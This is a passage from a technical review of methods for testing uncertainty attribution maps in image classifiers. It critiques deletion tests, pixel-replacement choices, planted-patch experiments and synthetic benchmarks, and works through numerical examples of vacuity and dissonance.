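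Jeong and colleagues also give two incompatible accounts of what the vacuity test should show. When describing the method, they expect removing high-vacuity regions to reduce uncertainty and increase belief. When explaining which results count as best, they write that effective attribution "causes rapid increases in vacuity upon removal". Neither account fits a map of missing evidence, for which vacuity should change little when the highest-vacuity pixels are removed first and rise rapidly when the lowest-vacuity pixels are removed first.

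It is also unclear which output the vacuity curves track, though it is probably belief or vacuity with the sign reversed. On MNIST, the average drop in the belief test is 0.84, so belief must have started at 0.84 or higher, leaving at most 0.16 for vacuity. The average drop in the vacuity test is 0.54 when the lowest-vacuity pixels are removed first, which is too large to be a fall in vacuity.

On either reading, removing high-vacuity pixels usually made the classifier less sure, contrary to the first account. When these pixels were removed first, the average was positive in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and saliency method, and −0.03 with a spread of 0.15 in the other. The pattern on MNIST fits a correct vacuity map fairly well. The figure for FullGrad was 0.13 when the highest-vacuity pixels were removed first and 0.54 when the lowest-vacuity pixels were. On CIFAR-10 the figures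 were 0.40 and 0.49, so the pixels that supposedly lacked evidence mattered almost as much as those that supplied it, although some of this may be general damage from overwriting so much of the image.

The dissonance test has a similar ambiguity, because Jeong and colleagues also justify its expected sign by saying that removing important pixels should decrease belief. If the curves track belief, a positive result shows that the marked pixels support the predicted class, not that they cause a conflict. Removing the rival class's evidence should increase belief in the predicted class, so a map that correctly ranked the rival's pixels first would score badly.

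A tester could easily fix most of these problems by running the same maps through the test again on images with high vacuity or high dissonance and plotting the score that each map explains. For dissonance, the tester would remove one competing region at a time and check that belief in the other class rises. For vacuity, deletion could at most confirm that the marked pixels carry little evidence.

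## Choosing what to put in place of removed pixels

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a deletion test has to replace the pixels it removes with something, such as flat grey, a blur or generated content. The replacement can make the image unlike those the network was trained on. This problem also affects tests of saliency maps, but it matters more for uncertainty maps because unfamiliar input is one of the things an uncertainty score should detect. The replacement can therefore create the uncertainty that the test is meant to measure.

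### How removal creates uncertainty

In the CIFAR-10 cat photo, the network found 12.5 units of evidence for cat and 13.2 for dog. Suppose a tester covers a patch that supplies a tenth of the evidence for each animal, and this makes the photo look so odd that the network finds only half as much evidence in the uncovered part as before.

| | Vacuity | Dissonance | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|
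| Original photo | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A tenth of the evidence lost | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| The same, and the rest halved by the odd patch | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Almost nine-tenths of the rise in vacuity comes from the odd patch and not from the evidence it covers.

Replacing pixels can make an image unfamiliar to the classifier. In tests of saliency maps, removing important pixels should lower the class probability, and unfamiliarity usually lowers it too, so the maps tend to look better than they are. Removing a cause of vacuity or entropy should lower that measure, but unfamiliarity raises it, so a good map can look useless. Unfamiliarity lowers dissonance, so a dissonance map can seem to work even if it is useless.

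Dividing dissonance by the total belief gives 0.97 in all three rows, which removes the artefact. No similar correction exists for vacuity, because it depends only on the total amount of evidence.

The problem is worst in networks that learned to assign high uncertainty to artificial images, such as Jeong and colleagues' network. Filling gaps with noise would add small patches of the kind of input to which this network learned to assign high uncertainty. Depending on the training loss, this could raise either vacuity or dissonance.

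Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, looked for a replacement that removes information without making the image unfamiliar. None of the existing replacements they tested did both, and inpainting didn't solve the problem either. They also ran networks on images made entirely of the replacement, which should favour no class, but with most replacements the networks confidently predicted one.

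Their own replacement is an image optimised to produce no activation in the layer before the output. It improves the trade-off for saliency maps. But in an evidential network, an image that produces no activation there should yield little evidence for any class, so the replacement itself would probably raise vacuity.

### What each replacement assumes and costs

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photos and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion test depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. They prove that this can happen even with a linear model. Suppose a score equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ and the two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.1. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.9, while setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.3, so the first matters more. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 raises the score by an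 average of 0.5 for the first pixel and 1.5 for the second, so the second matters more. In their proof, filling with zeros favours methods such as integrated gradients, and adding noise favours plain gradients.

| Replacement | What it assumes | Cost | Main risk for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, black or mean colour | A flat patch means nothing to the network | One run per step | The patch looks unfamiliar or counts as evidence |
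| Blur | The evidence is in fine detail | One run per step, plus choosing the strength | Coarse shapes and colours survive |
| Resampling from neighbouring pixels or other images | Borrowed pixels carry no evidence of their own | Several runs per step, to average over random draws | Visible seams or imported evidence |
| Generative inpainting | Generated content is realistic and neutral | A suitable generator and up to seconds per image | Invented evidence |
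| Adversarial perturbation | Pixels matter if tiny changes to them matter | Access to gradients | Nothing leaves the image |
| Retraining | A new network uses the same pixels as the old one | New networks for every map and removal level | The result describes a different network |

A flat fill colour can itself be evidence for a class. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white ones. Blacking out part of a black cat may strengthen the evidence for "black cat". If a grey cat produced conflicting evidence for the two classes, the same fill could resolve the conflict, and the map would appear to have located the source of the conflict even though the fill colour had resolved it.

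Blur is less conspicuous but may leave the cause of the uncertainty in place. For example, a light blur would remove the folds of the Statue of Liberty's robe but leave the spire-like shape that apparently counts as evidence for "church".

Retraining makes the replacement familiar to the network. The tester removes the top-ranked pixels from every training image and trains a new network on the altered images. For an ensemble of five networks, eight maps and five removal levels, this takes 200 training runs. The new network's uncertainty also shows how much information the remaining pixels contain, whereas the map was supposed to explain the old network. The new network may even learn from the outline of the removed area, since a grey patch in the shape of a cat is still good evidence for cat.

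### Two opposite rules for setting the blur

Perez and colleagues (2022) describe blurring tests as "notoriously dependent" on the strength of the blur, which the filter's standard deviation σ controls. They choose one σ for each task, the smallest that makes the classifier as uncertain as possible about fully blurred images. Wang and colleagues (2023) instead choose a separate σ for each image, searching from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.2 for the value that makes the classifier least uncertain about the blurred image.

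Suppose that fully blurring an image changes its uncertainty like this:

| σ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The 2022 rule would choose 10 and the 2023 rule would choose 4. The low value at 4 could mean that the blur removed some confusing detail, or that every network in the ensemble wrongly classifies the smear as a frog.

The 2022 rule is reasonable because an image blurred enough to maximize the network's uncertainty probably contains little evidence for any class. But every deletion curve then ends at high uncertainty, so the test tends to understate how much a map can remove. Using the smallest suitable σ limits this. When Perez and colleagues tried a much larger σ for detecting bags under the eyes, scores got worse, although region-based maps stayed fairly consistent. The gap between pixel-level and region-based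 maps therefore depended partly on the blur.

The same rule makes maps look better than they are in the insertion test, which divides by the entropy of the blurred image. With ten classes, that entropy can be as high as 3.3 bits. If the entropy falls to 0.03 bits once a digit is recognisable, the curve drops to 0.01. This probably helps explain why the test barely distinguished the methods on MNIST.

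The 2023 rule favours success because Wang and colleagues choose σ by the same quantity that they then report as the result. They argue, reasonably, that a fixed σ would be too weak for some images and too strong for others. They also don't make clear whether "the blurred image" means the whole image or only the map's top pixels. If it is only the top pixels, each map is scored at the best of 101 blur settings, on top of the running maximum over removal steps.

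This may be one reason the three methods in both papers all scored higher on MNIST in 2023. The rule may also suit blur integrated gradients, since that method uses blurring too. The method removed 97.1% of the epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 with at most 5% of the pixels blurred.

Neither rule works for dissonance. Maximising the dissonance of blurred images would select a blur that creates conflict, while minimising it would select one that destroys all the evidence, because dissonance can't exceed the total belief. For an evidential network, it seems better to use the same blur for both maps, choosing the weakest one that leaves almost no evidence for any class when the whole image is blurred. The tester should choose this blur on separate images and also report results at half and double its strength.

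### Adversarial perturbations

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid conspicuous replacements and instead change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. They use the network's gradient to choose the direction that makes the target class less likely. The test starts with all pixels changed and undoes the changes in the order the map ranks the pixels. If the map is good, the target class's probability quickly returns to its original value.

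They compared this test with deletion and insertion on 15 combinations of datasets and networks. Their 16 maps included a random map, which should always come last, and the output of an edge detector, which should come second to last. The table also gives the average Kendall's τ between the 15 rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| | Deletion | Insertion from black | Insertion from blur | Adversarial |
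|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map last (out of 15) | 2 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| Edge map second to last (out of 15) | 3 | 4 | 12 | 15 |
| Average Kendall's τ | 0.236 | 0.353 | 0.432 | 0.466 |
| Share of steps in the expected direction | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.654 | 0.967 |

The deletion results are worrying because the random map scored better on average than Grad-CAM (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better). The adversarial test does far better than deletion, but on consistency it is only slightly better than insertion from a blurred image.

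The adversarial test also has a built-in favourite. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at pixel $i$, the perturbation changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{255}\sum_i |g_i|$$

Undoing the change at pixel $i$ restores about $|g_i|/255$, so the best ranking orders pixels by gradient size. As expected, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, came first and plain gradients came second. But on insertion from a blurred image, plain gradients scored worst of the 14 real maps.

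A tester could adapt the method to find the pixels the score is most sensitive to by using the gradient of vacuity or dissonance instead. But changing pixels by one brightness level doesn't remove the statue from the photo, so it can't show whether the conflict would end if the statue were gone.

### Diffusion-based reconstruction

In their ICLR 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues fill in removed pixels with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image step by step. Their test keeps the top-ranked pixels, removes the others and measures how much of its confidence the network retains.

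An out-of-distribution detector was used to measure how unfamiliar the resulting images were. Its AUROC values show how well it told the altered images from real ones (0.5 is chance). ROAD, which takes less computation, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise.

| Replacement | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Diffusion | 0.686 | 0.645 |

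Diffusion is clearly better than zeros, but on ResNet-50 it improves only slightly on ROAD. With diffusion on that network, the detector still rates a reconstructed image as stranger than a real one about 69% of the time. That may be tolerable when testing a saliency map, but it's more worrying for an uncertainty map, because people also use uncertainty scores to detect strange images.

The new test also changed the rankings. A boundary-based version of integrated gradients came first of eleven methods with diffusion but ninth in the ordinary deletion test. Another method, ISA, came tenth with diffusion but first in the insertion test.

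Zhu and colleagues take smoother curves as further evidence for their test. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, Kendall's τ between the amount removed and the fall in confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.69. But their generator is designed to steer new content away from the predicted class. Removing more pixels leaves more room for content that lowers the confidence, so some of the steady decline would probably occur with any map.

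A good deletion curve for uncertainty should dip and then rise, so smoothness is the wrong standard for it. As in both papers, validation still needs to check whether a random map scores worse than the map being tested and whether the altered images still resemble the network's training images.

### Whether inpainting removes a conflict by inventing evidence

A generator that fills in removed pixels can add evidence of its own. Suppose the animal's face in the cat photo supplies half the evidence for each class. Removing the face without adding new evidence would lower dissonance from 0.70 to 0.55 and raise vacuity from 0.28 to 0.44. If the generator instead paints in a dog's face that adds 20 units of evidence for dog, dissonance falls to 0.29, and vacuity falls to 0.23 even though the tester removed half the original evidence. A map that marked the face would then seem to have found the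 cause of the conflict, although most of the drop in dissonance came from the evidence the generator added.

Generators probably have a systematic bias toward clear examples of a subject, because most of their training photos show them. Generating several fills for each image helps to expose this bias. If half the fills show dogs and half show cats, each filled image has low dissonance even though the fills conflict with one another. The tester should also track the units of evidence for each class. A large increase after a removal suggests that the fill has added features of that class, although removing pixels that counted against the class can have the same effect.

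Zhu and colleagues steer generated content away from the predicted class because it may otherwise support that class. That makes sense when the test measures confidence in one class. In the cat photo, however, dog leads by only 0.02, and steering away from dog could make the generated content look more like a cat. A version for uncertainty would have to stop the evidence for every class from growing. If it suppressed evidence too strongly, it would produce images with hardly any, and vacuity would rise again.

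A generator's invented content can be useful for testing maps of missing evidence. If a grey box hides a dog's muzzle, the generator will probably paint a muzzle, and vacuity should fall. If the box covers empty sky, the generator will probably paint more sky, and vacuity should hardly change. Because the muzzle is invented, a fall in vacuity shows only that the region could have held evidence.

### A procedure for comparing replacements

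1. Run the network on images made entirely of each replacement and on normal images with random patches replaced. Drop a replacement if the network confidently predicts a class from it alone, or if it resembles the artificial images used in training.
2. Keep at least three replacements that fail in different ways, such as the mean colour, a blur and a fill based on neighbouring pixels. Add inpainting if a suitable generator exists. At the 4 seconds per image and map that Zhu and colleagues report for their slowest setting, 500 images and six maps take about three hours and 20 minutes.
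3. Fix the blur strength and all other settings on separate images, before seeing any results.
4. For every map and replacement, make a matched random-removal curve. Remove the same number of pixels from random places, in patches of the same size and shape, because scattered dots and a solid block disturb a network differently. Moving the map's own mask to random positions is an easy way to do this. Most positions may fall on the background, so repeat the comparison with positions on the main object.
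5. Report the difference between the two curves along with the raw values. If removing the marked pixels lowers uncertainty by 0.05 and random removal raises it by 0.15, the map's advantage is 0.20. If both lower it by 0.05, the map has no advantage.
6. Rank the maps separately for each replacement, and report Kendall's τ between the rankings. Five maps form ten pairs, so if two pairs change order, τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. List the pairs that keep their order under every replacement.

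Deletion and insertion rankings need separate comparisons, because they can disagree for reasons other than the choice of replacement pixels. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165) of eleven methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

If one map beats another with every replacement, the tester can reasonably call it more faithful. If it wins only with blur, the result supports only the claim that it is better at finding pixels whose blurring lowers the score.

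## Planting known conflicts and gaps in images

A tester can plant conflicting evidence at a chosen place in an image and check whether the map marks a conflict there. To test for missing evidence, the tester hides something the classifier needs and checks whether the map marks the gap. In a deletion test, by contrast, nobody knows beforehand which pixels a correct map would mark.

However, the tester only knows where the image changed, which isn't necessarily what changed the uncertainty score.

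### Five ways to plant trouble

| Design | Where the trouble is | Score that should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a patch from another image | In the patch and in whatever it contradicts | Dissonance if the patch adds evidence for another class, vacuity if it covers evidence |
| Tile images of different classes | In separate tiles | Dissonance |
| Blend two images | Wherever both images have content | Dissonance, and possibly vacuity if the result looks unfamiliar |
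| Cover a decisive part | Under the cover | Vacuity |
| Add noise to a region | In that region | Aleatoric uncertainty if the training images had similar noise, otherwise epistemic uncertainty or vacuity |

In an ensemble, a planted conflict raises aleatoric uncertainty if each member is torn between the classes, and epistemic uncertainty if the members disagree.

Patch swaps are the hardest to predict, because a patch covers something as well as adding something. Suppose a photo gives a ten-class network 40 units of evidence for cat and none for anything else:

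| What the patch does | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.20 | 0 |
| Covers half the evidence for cat | 0.33 | 0 |
| Adds 20 units for dog and covers nothing important | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Does both | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the last row, half the evidence for cat is gone, but vacuity is the same as in the original photo because new evidence for dog replaces the lost evidence. A tester who wants to plant a gap therefore needs a cover that adds no evidence.

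Blending averages two photos pixel by pixel, which spreads the conflict over the whole image and leaves no particular region for the map to highlight. Blends therefore mainly test the score, which should peak when the two classes are about equally visible. Tiling puts the cat in one part of the image and the dog in another. The dissonance formula of Jeong and colleagues requires attribution to both classes at the same pixel, so their map could do well on blends and still fail on tiles.

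A patch of added noise can test either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, depending on whether the training data included similar noise. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) tested a network on images with nine levels of background noise, all within the range it was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty stayed about constant, while aleatoric uncertainty generally rose with the noise, except that it was unusually high at the lowest level. Noise outside the training range should raise epistemic uncertainty too.

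### The patch-swap experiment of 2023

Wang and colleagues ran a patch-swap test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photos of house numbers). In each test image, they replaced a random 10-by-10 patch with the pixels from the same location in a training image. They then kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most and mapped the epistemic uncertainty in each.

For each map, they searched for the 10-by-10 box with the highest average attribution. They compared it with the true patch by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A value above 0.5 counted as a detection. These are the detection rates for all eight methods:

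| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 0.285 | 0.375 | 0.124 |
| FullGrad | 0.285 | 0.295 | 0.114 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.114 |
| δ-CLUE | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.044 |
| CLUE | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.042 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.125 | 0.290 | 0.078 |
| Plain gradients | 0.090 | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| Random box (calculated) | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.043 |

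The last row isn't in the paper, but it's easy to derive. If the predicted box is $d_x$ pixels to the side of the true one and $d_y$ pixels above or below it, the two share an area of

$$A = (10 - |d_x|)(10 - |d_y|)$$

Together they cover $200 - A$ pixels, so a detection requires $A/(200 - A) > 0.5$, or $A > 66.7$. This holds exactly when $|d_x| + |d_y| \leq 3$, which allows 25 different offsets. A 10-by-10 box has 23 possible positions in each direction in a 32-by-32 image, or 529 in all. If both boxes are placed at random, the chance of a detection is

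$$P = \frac{1}{529^2}\sum_{|d_x|+|d_y| \leq 3}(23 - |d_x|)(23 - |d_y|) = \frac{11{,}957}{279{,}841} \approx 0.043$$

On SVHN, CLUE and its variant δ-CLUE perform at chance level, and integrated gradients, at 5.2%, is barely above it. The SVHN rates are all multiples of 1/500, and most are impossible with 200 images, so Wang and colleagues probably used 500. With 500 images, a rate near 4.3% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the integrated gradients result is indistinguishable from chance. Blur integrated gradients is above chance but finds fewer than one patch in twelve.

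UA-Backprop does best overall. On SVHN it finds patches about three times as often as a random box would, but it misses seven out of eight, and its lead over FullGrad and SmoothGrad is five images in 500. On CIFAR-10 it ties with FullGrad. Its only sizeable lead is on CIFAR-100, at 16 images in 200.

The average overlap follows a similar pattern. Random boxes have an expected intersection over union of about 0.094. On SVHN, δ-CLUE averages 0.105 and CLUE 0.115, compared with 0.217 for UA-Backprop.

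The patch-swap results also disagree with those of the blurring test in the same paper. Integrated gradients did slightly better than UA-Backprop in the blurring test on SVHN, but it can't find the swapped patches. Wang and colleagues suggest that such methods tend to mark scattered points and miss continuous regions. That's plausible, but it also means the scoring favours smooth maps. A method that correctly marks a few decisive pixels can score lower than one that spreads its attribution over a blob of about the right size.

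### When the patch isn't what moved the model

The main objection to planted tests is that the planted patch may not be what raised the uncertainty score. Pasting a patch of sky into another sky creates no conflict or gap. Pasting a patch of grass over a cat's face may raise the score only because it hides the face.

A correct conflict map should mark the evidence on both sides of the conflict. If the patch shows a dog's face and the rest of the photo shows a cat, the box with the highest average may land on the cat, and the patch-swap test would count that as a miss.

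An unfamiliar object can even lower a classifier's uncertainty. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) trained networks on medical images without a particular artefact, such as a ruler, and tested them on images that contained it. It compared each test image with a copy that had the artefact edited out, and found that the artefact could make the network more confident, partly because of correlations in the training data. When a ruler has this effect, a map that doesn't highlight it as a source of uncertainty would be correct.

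A network's reaction to an object can also depend on the object's colour. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-lesion classifier on images without ink marks and then showed it images with them. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. Red ink is similar in colour to the lesions that the network learned to look at. They also recoloured the colour charts in some photos, preserving the texture, to rule out other differences between the photos. Most of the 40 detection methods they tested across seven benchmarks did worse when an artefact looked unlike the region that the network relies on.

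The effect was larger for scores based on a network's internal features than for those based on its output. Vacuity is computed from the output, so it may be less affected, but a tester should still plant objects in several colours.

### Checking that the score rises and falls

The remedy is to measure the score before and after planting the patch. An image belongs in the test only if the patch raises the score that the map explains and restoring the original content lowers it again.

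Restoring all the original pixels recreates the original image, so the score has to return to its starting value regardless of what raised it. Restoring the patch in stages is more informative. In a 10-by-10 patch, 36 of the 100 pixels lie along the border. If the tester restores the 64 inner pixels and the score stays high, the seam was responsible rather than the content.

Another useful comparison is a patch from a different photo of the same class, which also leaves a seam but shouldn't add a conflict. Suppose the scores for one image are:

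| Version of the image | Dissonance |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 |
| Patch from another class | 0.55 |
| Patch from the same class | 0.25 |
| Only the border of the foreign patch | 0.20 |

The foreign patch raises dissonance by 0.45, but a patch from the same class raises it by 0.15, so only the remaining 0.30 is due to the change of class. The tester can make the seam less visible by fading the edges of the patch into the photo, although this creates a small blend of the two images. Scoring an edge detector's output as if it were an uncertainty map shows how well the patch can be located from its seam alone.

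Another check for a conflict is to cover the evidence on the other side, such as the cat's face, which should also lower the dissonance. If it does, the conflict map should mark both places, and the scoring should accept either.

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) includes a test with an adversarial patch, a small pattern optimised to force a particular prediction. Such a patch clearly affects the model's output. One could optimise a patch to raise dissonance or vacuity instead, but it would probably look unlike anything in the training set. Patches are therefore better for testing whether a map can find a known cause at all than for testing whether it can separate missing from conflicting evidence.

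### What selection does to the chance rate

Wang and colleagues chose the images whose uncertainty rose most. This removes many patches that had no effect, but it also skews the sample toward the largest increases. If they modified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the 200 they kept are the top 2%, so the result provides little evidence about milder conflicts.

The surviving patches are also likely to lie near the centre, where the objects usually are, and this raises the chance rate. If every selected patch were within five pixels of the centre in each direction, there would be 11 × 11 = 121 possible positions, and a box fixed at the centre would match 25 of them, or 21%. A map that always marked the centre would then equal CLUE's result on CIFAR-10 and beat three other methods.

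The paper doesn't report where the selected patches were, so it's unclear how much a shared preference for the centre in the patches and maps affected the detection rate. The tester can measure this by pairing each map with the patch location from a different selected image. The detection rate for these mismatched pairs is a fairer chance rate than 4.3%, because it includes the effect of any such preference.

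The tester should also report how many planted images passed the check on the score. If only 200 of 10,000 did, most of the planted conflicts and gaps had little effect on the network.

### Tiles that can't influence each other

When an image is made of tiles, the tester can change the network to control what affects its output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, start with an existing test for saliency maps. The test arranges four photos of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid, each of which the network classifies with at least 99% confidence on its own. The map for one class should put its positive attribution in that class's tile. The score is the share of positive attribution in that tile, and a uniform map scores 0.25.

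However, an ordinary network processes the whole grid. If two tiles show different breeds of dog, features of the second dog can raise the score for the first breed. A map that marks both dogs may be faithful, even though the test counts the second one as an error.

Rao and colleagues therefore process each tile separately and give it its own classification head. Pixels outside a tile can't affect that tile's output, so any attribution to them must be wrong. They also put a second photo of the first tile's class in the opposite corner. Some attribution methods still marked the second photo, which shows that these methods respond to what a class looks like even where the network can't be using it.

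They tested only saliency maps, but the idea would suit evidential networks well. One could compute the evidence for each tile separately and add it up. With ten classes, and assuming that each animal photo yields 30 units of evidence and each photo of grass yields none, the scores would be:

| The four tiles | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog, grass, grass | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Cat, another cat, grass, grass | 0.14 | 0 |
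| Cat, grass, grass, grass | 0.25 | 0 |

Replacing the dog with a second cat removes the conflict without changing vacuity, and replacing the second cat with grass raises vacuity without creating a conflict. In the first grid, a conflict map should put all its attribution on the cat and the dog, whereas a uniform map would put half there. The network can't detect seams between tiles because no part of it processes two tiles together.

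However, nobody uses such a network. A map that fails on one is clearly faulty, but a map that passes could still fail on an ordinary network, where evidence from different regions interacts.

### Designing the network as well as the data

A trained network may not use the features that the tester put in the images, even when the tester has perfect control over them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, made synthetic images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label. Their network reached 100% training accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would leave the centre blank, so anyone who compared it with the design would score it poorly.

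They avoid this by setting the network's weights by hand. Their main network looks at coloured patches on a plain background and reports which colour covers the most pixels. For each target colour $(R, G, B)$, it computes

$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

where $(r, g, b)$ is the colour of a pixel and each $I$ is 1 if that component matches the target and 0 otherwise. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is therefore 1 only when all three components match, and the network adds up these ones for each colour. Every pixel in a coloured patch matters, and all pixels of the same colour matter equally. The network can also simulate unfamiliar input, because any colour outside the design switches on extra channels with random connections.

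This could easily become a test for uncertainty maps if each counted pixel were treated as 0.1 units of evidence. With three classes, 100 orange pixels and 50 blue ones give a vacuity of 0.17 and a dissonance of 0.56. Painting over the blue patch in the background colour lowers dissonance to zero and raises vacuity to 0.23. Choosing a replacement colour is not a problem here because the background is neutral.

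The tester still has to specify whether the map should show the effect of painting over single pixels or whole patches. Painting over one orange pixel raises dissonance slightly, because it makes the two sides more equal, while painting over the whole orange patch removes the conflict. The whole-patch effect is probably the better reference for a map meant to show where evidence conflicts.

Rendered images are a compromise between hand-set networks and ordinary photos. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds whose class depends on parts such as the beak and wings. Removing a part leaves a clean picture of the bird without it. The tester runs a trained network on both pictures and takes the change in its output as the part's true importance. This measures the effect of each part, so it doesn't assume that the network uses the intended ones. The same comparison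 works with vacuity or dissonance as the output. Giving a bird another species' beak would plant a conflict without leaving a seam in the image.

### Controlled noise and out-of-range features

Another approach is to build the cause of the uncertainty into the training data. In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023) generated a table with 75 features, 70 of which determined the target's mean and the other five its noise level. They trained a network to predict both the target and its variance, then applied standard attribution methods to the predicted variance.

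One measure was the share of the five noise features that a method found for each example. The best method, which used SHAP, scored 0.85 with a simple noise pattern and 0.70 with a complex one. CLUE scored 0.07 with both, the same as a random ranking would (5/75, or 0.067).

A random ranking scores higher when noise features make up more of the dataset. Iversen and colleagues added five noise features to a wine dataset with 11 features of its own, so a random ranking would score 5/16, or 0.31. CLUE's score of 0.38 in the simpler setting is therefore a smaller improvement than it appears. CLUE did find the noise features when the team averaged its attributions over the 200 most uncertain synthetic examples, so its low scores may come partly from examples with little uncertainty to explain.

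They also made an image version, MNIST+U. Each image contains a white and a grey handwritten digit in different corners. The white digit sets the average of the label, and the grey digit sets the standard deviation of the noise added to it. For example, if the white digit is 7 and the grey digit is 2, the label is 7 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. A correct uncertainty map should mark the grey digit.

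Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network one layer at a time, was best at identifying which digit caused the uncertainty. Integrated gradients gave both digits similar attribution, so it found them but didn't show which was responsible. No seam or odd texture reveals which digit it was, because the network was trained on images of the same kind. But the test covers only aleatoric uncertainty in predicting a number, so it can't validate a map of missing evidence.

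The simplest counterpart for epistemic uncertainty is a feature outside its training range. In *Using Explainable AI to Measure Feature Contribution to Uncertainty*, Brown and Talbert (2022) trained a network on a synthetic table with two features, each within strict limits. They counted how often the feature outside its limits got the highest uncertainty attribution. When one feature is out of range, random guessing would pick it half the time.

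Schiller and colleagues argue that this kind of test measures what they call conveyance, meaning how reliably uncertainty reaches the map from where one expects it to arise. They say it doesn't measure correctness, because it relies on prior beliefs and ignores the model's internals. In their image test, which inverted patches of handwritten digits, the altered patches fell in the maps' rankings instead of rising. Without a check that inverting a patch raised the uncertainty, it's hard to tell whether the maps failed or the inversion didn't have the intended effect.

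### Networks trained on mixed images

Many developers train classifiers on images that resemble planted conflicts. Mixup blends two training images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one into another. Both mix the labels in the same proportions as the images. If a patch from a dog photo covers 10% of a cat photo, the label becomes 90% cat and 10% dog.

Training on mixed images can decide the result of a planted test in advance. Under the formula from Shen and colleagues, with ten classes and λ = 0.01, an evidential network trained on equal blends should give them a dissonance of 0.91. It would pass a blending test because it was trained to give blends high dissonance. For the photo with a 10-by-10 patch, the target dissonance is only about 0.18, whether the patch contains the dog's whole face or only grass, because CutMix sets the label by area. The training therefore encourages the network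 to treat a small pasted rectangle as weak evidence for another class, whatever it shows.

PixMix mixes images with patterns such as fractals and keeps the original label. A network trained this way may learn to ignore foreign texture, so a planted patch might not raise its uncertainty.

Mixed training can also change the maps themselves. Won, Bae and Kim (2023), in *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks*, compared ImageNet classifiers using five saliency methods and measured how much of the attribution fell inside a box around the object:

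| Training | Accuracy | Attribution inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 0.559 |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 0.489 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.500 |
| SaliencyMix | 78.7% | 0.476 |
| RecursiveMix | 79.2% | 0.530 |
| PixMix | 77.4% | 0.524 |

All five kinds of mixing improved accuracy but reduced the share of saliency inside the human-drawn box. Much of the drop for Mixup, CutMix and SaliencyMix comes from one saliency method, guided backpropagation. Without it, the share for CutMix falls from 0.536 to 0.504 instead of from 0.559 to 0.500. Won and colleagues attribute much of the harm to mixing the labels, but label mixing can't be the whole explanation because PixMix doesn't mix labels and also scores lower. The box is also an imperfect reference, since a classifier may rely on the background.

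They also point out that some networks cope better with covered regions than others, which distorts comparisons in deletion tests. Tests with planted gaps have the same problem. If a network has learned to recognise a dog without its muzzle, covering the muzzle should raise vacuity only a little, and a faithful map should mark it only faintly. Reports of planted tests should therefore state how the network was trained, and preferably include a repeat of the test on a network trained without mixing.

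### A paired design for missing and conflicting evidence

Testers can avoid most of these problems by changing the training data and keeping the test images the same. They choose a feature, such as a ball lying next to the animal, and train three networks that differ only in how that feature appears in their training data. All three also train on ordinary photos of cats and dogs without a ball.

| Network | Training photos with a ball | Effect of the ball on vacuity | Effect of the ball on dissonance |
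|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Correct labels | Little or none | Little or none |
| Gap | None | Rises | Little or none |
| Conflict | "Cat" or "dog" at random | Little or none | Rises |

At test time, all three networks get the same photos, each with and without the ball. The gap network's vacuity map should mark the ball, and so should the conflict network's dissonance map. Neither map should mark it for the familiar network. Seams, brightness and position can't explain a difference between the networks, because the pixels are identical.

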